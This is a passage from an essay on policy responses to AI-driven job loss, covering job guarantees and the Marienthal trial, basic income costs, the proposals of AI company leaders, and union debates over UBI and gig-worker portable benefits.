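Tcherneva guessed that 12 million people would take a living-wage job if one were available. Paying them all $15 an hour full-time would cost about $375 billion a year, not counting benefits, materials and supervisors. That is far less than the gross cost of a UBI. But if the jobs were good, people in worse private jobs would apply too, raising the number above 12 million. In a slump as deep as the one in spring 2020, the number could double.

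It is also hard to make the jobs both useful and temporary. An old man who gets his meals delivered still needs them during a boom, when the person who brings them may leave for a better-paid job. A city could make her job permanent, but then it would be hiring more public employees, which it could do without a job guarantee. Edwards avoids part of this problem by proposing a "job option" only for long-term unemployed people who would benefit from it.

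Hanauer answered people who expect government workers to be lazy by saying that any big company could probably lose a third of its staff without noticing. That is an odd claim to make in an episode about AI job loss, because if he is right, many companies could start cutting jobs before the software is any good.

### The trial in Marienthal

Maximilian Kasy, who made the case for UBI over wage subsidies, also helped run a trial of a job guarantee. He and Lukas Lehner, then both economists at Oxford, described it on *Pitchfork Economics* in 2023. They chose Marienthal for the trial, an Austrian factory town where almost everybody lost their job in the Great Depression. Researchers who went there in the 1930s found that people had lost their daily routine, friends and sense of purpose along with their wages.

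The new program began in 2020 and offered a job to every resident who had been unemployed for a year or more. Participants first took an eight-week course. Some joined private employers, and the government paid all of their labor costs for three months and two-thirds for the next nine. Others worked for a new social enterprise, where they did carpentry, gardening or renovation, or helped elderly neighbors. A few invented their own jobs, such as planning a bike trail. The researchers randomly chose who started earlier, so they could compare people who already had the job with those still waiting.

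Nearly everyone accepted, though there was no penalty for refusing. Long-term unemployment in the town almost disappeared, and Kasy and Lehner found little or no sign that the program had destroyed other jobs. Participants reported more purpose, daily structure and social contact, the reverse of what had happened in the 1930s.

These results support Hanauer's belief that people need something to do, and they are stronger evidence than any cash trial offers against it. But the first comparison covered only 62 people, who were not much like office workers who have lost their jobs to AI. Half were over 50, half had no more than a minimum education, and a third had a medical condition that limited what they could do. Fewer than half found work with a private employer, even when the government paid the whole wage at first. A job guarantee for several million people would also need several hundred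 thousand supervisors and many project ideas as good as the bike trail.

Kasy and Lehner treated their program as compatible with basic income. Kasy said the two could be combined, giving cash to everyone and a job to those who want one.

### When there is no paycheck to raise

The main weakness in Hanauer's position is that wage rules help only people with jobs. This matters more if AI reduces the total amount of paid work than if it moves workers into different jobs.

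Total employment has shown little sign of falling so far. The Ringer's *The Case Against the AI Job Apocalypse* (2026) reported in May that even software engineering jobs were still growing, though AI is very good at writing code. In July, EconoFact's *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* (2026) described the effects on labor markets as "not very much" yet. Labor's share of American income has fallen since about 2000, but most of that decline came before companies had AI systems like today's, so Hanauer's argument about bargaining power explains it at least as well as AI does.

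Edwards expects the change to be slow, because companies take years to adopt a new technology. She said almost a century of US productivity figures shows no sudden jump from the computer or the internet. But companies can get a new AI model on the day it is released, without waiting for new machines, so the past may be a poor guide to how fast this change will happen.

Hanauer and Edwards have a good plan if AI displaces some workers and others find new jobs. Edwards writes that the top tenth of workers average about $250,000 a year and everyone else about $45,000, a ratio of almost six to one, up from less than four to one before 1980. Under their plan, someone who falls out of the top group would still take a huge pay cut, but she would have sick leave, predictable hours and an income while she looked for work. A UBI of $1,000 a month would replace very little of her salary, whereas unemployment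 insurance is based on her previous earnings.

If AI permanently lowers total employment, a higher minimum wage won't help the people left without work. Edwards's insurance would help them for a while, but eventually they would need either a public job or a permanent income. Edwards has seen estimates of 5 to 15 million lost jobs. Guaranteed work for 15 million people at $15 an hour would cost about $470 billion a year in wages. The government would have to fund this while losing the income and payroll taxes those people used to pay.

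The obvious source of money is the companies that gained from AI. Representative Greg Casar of Texas proposes taxing AI providers and using the revenue to create jobs for unemployed Americans instead of a UBI. He points out that an employer who replaces a worker with a machine now saves the payroll tax on her wages. Casar's tax would give Hanauer's job guarantee a source of funding, but advocates of UBI want to tax the same companies, so the two sides disagree mainly about whether people should have to work for the money. Evidence from Marienthal suggests many would want to, provided the work was useful. It would be harder to convince them that the public jobs were useful if AI could do those more cheaply too.

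### An income floor and a dividend

Basic income advocates say Hanauer and Edwards are attacking a policy the advocates don't support. In *Eduardo Porter is Still Wrong About UBI and AI*, a reply to a journalist who had made similar criticisms, Santens described UBI as a floor that people can build on with earnings, not a replacement for everybody's paycheck. He called it a dividend from technology that depends on public research and on writing by billions of people who weren't paid for it. He also wants shorter workweeks, stronger unions and, if necessary, public employment, so he isn't far from Hanauer on policy.

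An income floor protects people whom Edwards's insurance would not cover, such as a graduate who never gets a first job or a freelancer who gradually loses work. It also keeps customers spending during a wave of layoffs, which ought to appeal to Hanauer.

Citing a paper by Karl Widerquist and Jack Rossbach, Santens now puts the net cost of a UBI of $16,000 per adult and $8,000 per child at only $605 billion to $649 billion a year. A parent of two would get $32,000, far more than a higher minimum wage could provide. But the estimate assumes a 50 percent tax on earnings until recipients have paid back the benefit, which a single adult would do at $32,000 of earnings. This would heavily tax the low-paid work that Hanauer wants to make more rewarding.

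Santens's job forecasts also deserve some caution, given what happened with truck drivers. He expects AI to disrupt 10% to 25% of jobs, and cites a World Economic Forum estimate of 22% by 2030. That estimate counts new jobs as well as lost ones, and the Forum expected more gains than losses.

### Who would pay?

Hanauer's charge of self-dealing doesn't fit what the leaders of the two best-known AI companies now propose. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, said in June 2026 that a UBI might be necessary if AI permanently reduced the demand for labor. According to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic CEO Floats Tax on AI Firms to Fund Universal Income* (2026), he would pay for it by taxing "relevant companies" or raising the capital gains tax. Either would cost Amodei and his shareholders money. He wanted to try other measures first. *Anthropic’s Amodei Advocates for AI-Related Job Displacement Plan* (2026)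 lists wage insurance for people forced into lower-paid work, tax incentives to retain staff, and training grants. These are much closer to Edwards's ideas than to a check for an idle class.

Sam Altman now partly agrees with Hanauer. In an interview quoted in *Sam Altman No Longer Believes In Universal Basic Income*, he said that a fixed cash payment might be useful but wouldn't give people a share in the gains as income shifts from labor to capital. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's April policy paper suggested higher taxes on capital gains "at the top," corporate income and automated labor. The paper also proposed a public wealth fund that would pay its returns directly to citizens, which looks much like the fund Hanauer defended in June.

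There are still reasons for suspicion. The Decoder noted that OpenAI didn't specify in its paper who would put money into the fund. Axios' *AI billionaires brace for pitchforks* (2026) reported that Altman now favors "universal basic compute," which would give people access to AI's productive power instead of cash. OpenAI sells that access, so it would make a lot of money if a government bought it for everyone.

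The charge fits Elon Musk better. He has called for "universal HIGH INCOME" paid through federal checks, and argues that robots will produce so much growth that the payments won't cause inflation. Jesse Rothstein, the economist who simulated the EITC, told The Washington Post that the only way to pay for a UBI is to tax the enormously rich people who own the machines, according to Slashdot's *Tech CEOs Call for a Universal Basic Income*. Santens, who has campaigned for basic income for more than a decade, didn't welcome Musk's support and called it "a marketing tactic."

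## David Rolf and the unions' disagreement over basic income

David Rolf, the union leader who wrote the 2015 Shared Security plan with Hanauer, endorsed a UBI about 18 months later. He was the founding president of SEIU 775, a branch of the Service Employees International Union (SEIU) for care workers in Washington and Montana, and led it from 2002 to 2018. According to Capital & Main's *The Most Successful Union Organizer in America*, the branch grew from 1,600 members to 45,000 under him. Rolf also led the first successful campaigns for a $15 minimum wage, in the airport town of SeaTac in 2013 and in Seattle in 2014, and wrote a book about the movement, *The Fight for Fifteen* (2016).

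Home care is an unlikely industry for a union because aides work alone in their clients' homes, usually for public money, and it isn't obvious who would bargain with them. In 2001, Washington voters passed Initiative 775, which created a state agency to act as the aides' employer in negotiations. Rolf's union took its number from the initiative. When Katherine Stone later asked who counts as the employer under his plan with Hanauer, Rolf already had practical experience with the question.

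### A union president for basic income

In December 2016 Rolf signed the Economic Security Project's *Statement of Belief, Signed by 100+ Leaders* (2016), as did Scott Santens and Sam Altman. The statement committed its signers only to research and experiment with cash payments. Rolf went further in an essay for the same group, *Why would a Labor Leader Support a Universal Basic Income?* (2016), where he called basic income "an end-run around the failings of modern economies."

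Rolf did not know whether robots would take most jobs. He shared Hanauer's view of past inventions but wanted a basic income ready in case this time was different. He thought the case for one was strong either way, because wages had been flat for decades and steady jobs were becoming rare. Higher minimum wages had helped, he wrote, but the forces holding down pay were now too strong for a "much-weakened labor movement to directly defeat."

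Rolf made this admission just after winning a $15 wage in two cities. He had done as much as anyone to raise labor standards, but he didn't think higher standards were enough. Hanauer, by contrast, would later say that they could solve 90% of the economy's problems.

He was less convincing about how to fund a basic income. In KUOW's *What if Trump's government paid you to be a couch potato?* (January 2017), he said the government could pool what it spent on cash welfare, housing vouchers, food stamps and similar aid, and give it directly to people. Those three programs cost the federal government about $105 billion a year at the time. Divided among 250 million adults, that comes to $35 a month, compared with the $1,000 payment discussed in the interview. Adding the Earned Income Tax Credit and Supplemental Security Income, which supports poor people who are old or disabled, would raise it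 to about $75. A single mother who lost several hundred dollars a month in food stamps would be much worse off.

Rolf presented the idea as something conservatives might like, so he may have been trying to interest them. The statement he had signed seven weeks earlier mentioned protecting the existing safety net. He also called basic income a "horizon issue," comparing it to health care reform in the 1960s, so he wasn't expecting anyone to enact his budget soon.

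It is unclear whether Rolf still supports a UBI. He and Corrie Watterson contributed to a Boston Review forum on basic income in May 2017, but none of the later titles in his *Published Work*, which runs to 2020, mentions it. Most are about wages, unions and the pandemic. He appeared on Hanauer's podcast in July 2019 to discuss the decline of worker power, a month before Hanauer and Paul Constant criticized UBI on the show.

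### The investor and the organizer

Hanauer and Rolf both blame low pay on employers' power and the politicians who increased it, but Rolf blames technology more than Hanauer does. He told KUOW that American factories had lost more jobs to robotics than to China, whereas he and Hanauer had dismissed technology as an explanation for the decline of the middle class in their essay. Both claims can be true, because a country can lose factory jobs to robots and still choose to make its service jobs pay well. But they suggest different levels of confidence in what a wage law can achieve.

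Although Rolf was a union leader, his essay doesn't mention helping workers bargain or strike among the seven benefits it lists for a basic income, which include less poverty, more new businesses and more consumer spending. Hanauer, an investor, agreed with Santens in 2015 that a guaranteed income could shift power from owners to workers, but he later worried more that it would subsidize bad employers.

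That worry applies to Rolf's funding idea. Under Hanauer and Rolf's joint plan, the company that pays a worker also pays for her benefits. If the government instead funded a basic income by pooling existing aid, much of the money would come from aid to poor people, and companies that pay low wages would owe nothing extra. Hanauer's complaint that UBI frees employers from their responsibility to workers is fair for that version, though funding it with a tax on profits or high incomes would largely answer the complaint.

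They differ most over the purpose of a raise. Hanauer wants workers to have money to spend. If a home care aide gets the equivalent of an extra $2 an hour and spends it at the supermarket, the owner benefits equally whether the money came from a new law, a union contract or a government check. Hanauer's preference for wages over a UBI must therefore rest on his other objections to a UBI.

An organizer has a reason to care how workers got a raise. Aides who won one through a union still have the union when their contract expires, and can use it to ask for more. SEIU 775's members also gained health insurance, a retirement plan and a training school. A minimum wage law can reach far more people, but they don't have to join anything to benefit, and may have no organization to defend the law if a later legislature weakens it.

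Hanauer mostly wants the law to set the wage, while Rolf also wants it to help workers build organizations. These need not be the traditional kind, which, according to SEIU 775, he has called "old broken down machinery." In *A Roadmap to Rebuilding Worker Power* (2018), he looked at alternatives such as bargaining for a whole industry at once and having unions administer public benefits. Bard College's *Bard Alumnus David Rolf '92 Writes about Union Representation for Newsweek* (2023) describes a *Newsweek* article in which he blames broken labor law for workers' difficulties.

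### Andy Stern's forecast

Andy Stern, a former president of the whole SEIU, which has about 2 million members, supported UBI for a different reason. He resigned in 2010 because, as he explained in the World Economic Forum's *We must attack poverty at its core*, he could no longer predict where the economy or the labor movement was going. After four years of study, he concluded that technology would leave the country with "perhaps tens of millions" fewer jobs, and that the remaining work would be either very well paid or temporary and insecure.

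Unions would shrink along with the jobs, because they would have fewer dues-paying members and less to bargain over. Stern thought they already played a "particularly boutique role" in the economy, as quoted in Reason's *Labor Unions Now Play a Particularly Boutique Role in the Economy*. His book *Raising the Floor* proposed $1,000 a month for every adult up to 65. Andrew Yang later credited Stern with inspiring the plan at the center of his presidential campaign.

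Stern's forecast hasn't come true so far. American employers have added more than 10 million jobs since he published the book in 2016. He gave no deadline, and AI may yet prove him right, but his case for a basic income depends on the forecast much more than Rolf's does. If jobs remain but pay badly, Rolf still has his reasons to want one, while Stern is left mainly with his argument that cash is the most direct way to end poverty.

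He also had high hopes for a trial in Finland, which he expected to be the most rigorous yet in a rich country. The Finnish government gave 2,000 unemployed people €560 a month in 2017 and 2018. In the second year they worked about six days more than the comparison group, though the government had changed the unemployment benefit rules in the meantime. The result is mildly encouraging about work but provides no evidence about unions.

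### Would a monthly check help a union?

Stern argued about this with Brishen Rogers, a law professor at Temple University, on the labor law blog OnLabor. Rogers had written that supporters of UBI should also support labor law reform. In his reply, *In Response to Why UBI Proponents Should Support Labor Law Reform*, Stern agreed that workers do better with strong organizations. He also had his own proposal to let states experiment with labor law, but he and Rogers disagreed about whether to fight for UBI or labor law reform first.

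Stern wanted a "big leap" made possible by unusual alliances, and pointed to the sudden success of same-sex marriage. Rogers replied that big economic reforms have usually followed wars, depressions or violent unrest. He added that a generous UBI would have to "lower the ceiling" by taxing the rich heavily, and he doubted that libertarians and technology executives would stay in the alliance if it did. He preferred to build up unions and win popular programs first, though he would accept a smaller payment along the way if it didn't require big cuts elsewhere.

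The pandemic gave Rogers some support. In 2021 Congress paid most families up to $300 a month for each child, whether or not the parents worked, then let the payments lapse at the end of the year. The crisis had made such a large change possible, but no coalition was strong enough to sustain it.

Another contributor to OnLabor doubted that labor should want a UBI at all, arguing that for each thing a UBI is supposed to do, some existing policy does it better. More generous unemployment insurance would give workers bargaining power far more cheaply. If machines did reduce the need for labor, the government could shorten the working week and share out the remaining jobs.

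Unemployment insurance is a weaker substitute than the critic suggests, because it generally doesn't pay people who quit. A cashier who quits to get away from an abusive manager gets nothing, though Kathryn Anne Edwards's plan would cover workers like her. Strikers don't normally qualify either, although a few states, including New York, pay them after a waiting period. Shorter hours could spread work among more people, but low-paid workers would need higher hourly wages to keep the same income.

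Basic income would help unions most directly during strikes. Writing on the same blog in 2021, the labor lawyer Tascha Shahriari-Parsa compared a UBI to a strike fund, as Dorian Warren did, and added that it would let unions use less of their bargaining strength to secure basic pay. At $1,000 a month, a UBI would provide about $230 a week, a little under half of what the United Auto Workers paid its members during their 2023 strike. That could matter a great deal to a new union with no savings, although replacement workers would get the same payment.

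Shahriari-Parsa also identified a limit to what any union can do about automation. Workers gain leverage by refusing to work, but a strike doesn't pressure an employer who no longer needs them. Hotel workers went on strike in 2018 and won training and a say in how their employers introduced new technology. Such agreements can make automation fairer, but they can't stop every layoff, and a UBI would still reach the people who lost their jobs.

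Some union leaders fear that workers with a secure income wouldn't bother to join. An advocate of basic income recalled in Common Dreams (2020) that a senior Italian unionist gave him this explanation when he asked why union leaders were the policy's fiercest opponents. The fear has some basis, because unions in Finland, Sweden and Denmark have long run much of the unemployment insurance, which gives people a reason to join. Finnish membership fell after an independent fund began offering the same insurance in the 1990s. A government check wouldn't give people a reason to join a union, but it might if unions administered part of the benefit system, as Rolf has considered.

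British unions seem less hostile. *Basic Income for Net Zero* (2025) reports that they saw basic income as protection against AI and a source of bargaining power, but wanted large trials, progressive funding and assurances against exploitation before committing to it.

Rogers (2017) complained in the Boston Review forum that enthusiasm for basic income was already diverting attention from unions. He said foundations were putting so much money into the "future of work" that some of his colleagues could not get funding to study work as it was. He also said he had never seen a technology leader call for a basic income together with a high minimum wage and much stronger unions. Rolf campaigned for all three, but he ran a union, and the executives who signed the same statement did not have to accept unions.

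Basic income would probably help workers who already have a union more than it would help others start one. It would make a strike easier to survive, but workers starting a union would still have to persuade their colleagues to join, and American employers would still have many legal ways to resist them.

### Uber and the fate of portable benefits

The benefit accounts Hanauer and Rolf proposed in 2015 later won the support of Dara Khosrowshahi, the chief executive of Uber. On January 23, 2018, the three published an open letter, *Building a Portable Benefits System for Today's World*. They asked leaders in Washington State to create benefits that would follow workers from job to job, whether they were legally employees or contractors.

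Rolf had earlier been firmer about that distinction. His Daily Beast article about the California ruling on an Uber driver was headlined "Uber Drivers: You Bet They're Employees." The letter set the question aside at an awkward moment, because the Teamsters were trying to organize Uber drivers in Seattle under a city law that business groups were fighting in court. Critics in the labor movement thought Uber wanted to offer a few cheap benefits in exchange for never having to treat its drivers as employees.

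The example of Zoe, the invented hotel clerk who also drives for Uber, shows what contractor status is worth to the company. Her driving brought in about $7,800 a year. If she is a contractor, Uber doesn't pay the employer's 7.65% share of Social Security and Medicare taxes, which saves it $597. That would cover almost all of the paid leave Hanauer and Rolf wanted Uber to fund. Uber would still owe her no overtime or federal minimum wage, and she would have no federal right to form a union.

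The original plan guarded against this by making contributions compulsory and combining them with higher labor standards. Washington legislators introduced bills in 2017 and 2019 to require contributions from gig companies, but neither passed. A federal bill to fund local experiments also failed.

In 2020, California's voters approved Proposition 22, a version much closer to what the critics had feared. Uber and other companies spent about $200 million backing the measure, which made app-based drivers contractors with some guaranteed pay and a health insurance subsidy. The pay guarantee covers only the time a driver spends on a trip or on the way to a passenger, not the time spent waiting for the next request. The SEIU fought the measure in court, but the state's supreme court upheld it in 2024. Washington gave drivers better terms in 2022, when it kept them as contractors but guaranteed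 them minimum rates, paid sick leave and workers' compensation.

Under most of the more recent laws on benefit accounts, company contributions are voluntary. Utah passed a law in 2023 that lets companies contribute to contractors' benefits without those contributions being used as evidence that the workers are employees. In 2025, Tennessee and Alabama passed laws to encourage such accounts, and Republican senators proposed national legislation in July. In a Pennsylvania trial, the delivery company DoorDash contributed 4% of eligible workers' earnings before tips. At that rate, Zoe would receive $312 a year from her driving toward all her benefits, about half of what the 2015 plan would have set aside for paid leave alone.

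Federal policy has also shifted in the companies' favor. In May 2025 the Department of Labor stopped applying a 2024 rule that had made it harder to classify workers as contractors. In some states, a company can now offer a small account with less worry that it will have to provide everything else.

Drivers have made more progress on collective bargaining. Massachusetts voters gave them the right to unionize in 2024, and California passed a similar law in 2025 that took effect in January 2026. The SEIU supported both. Drivers in these states can bargain with companies across the industry while remaining contractors, which is close to one of the models Rolf examined in his *Roadmap*. They can demand better benefits than a company would volunteer, at least as long as the company needs drivers.
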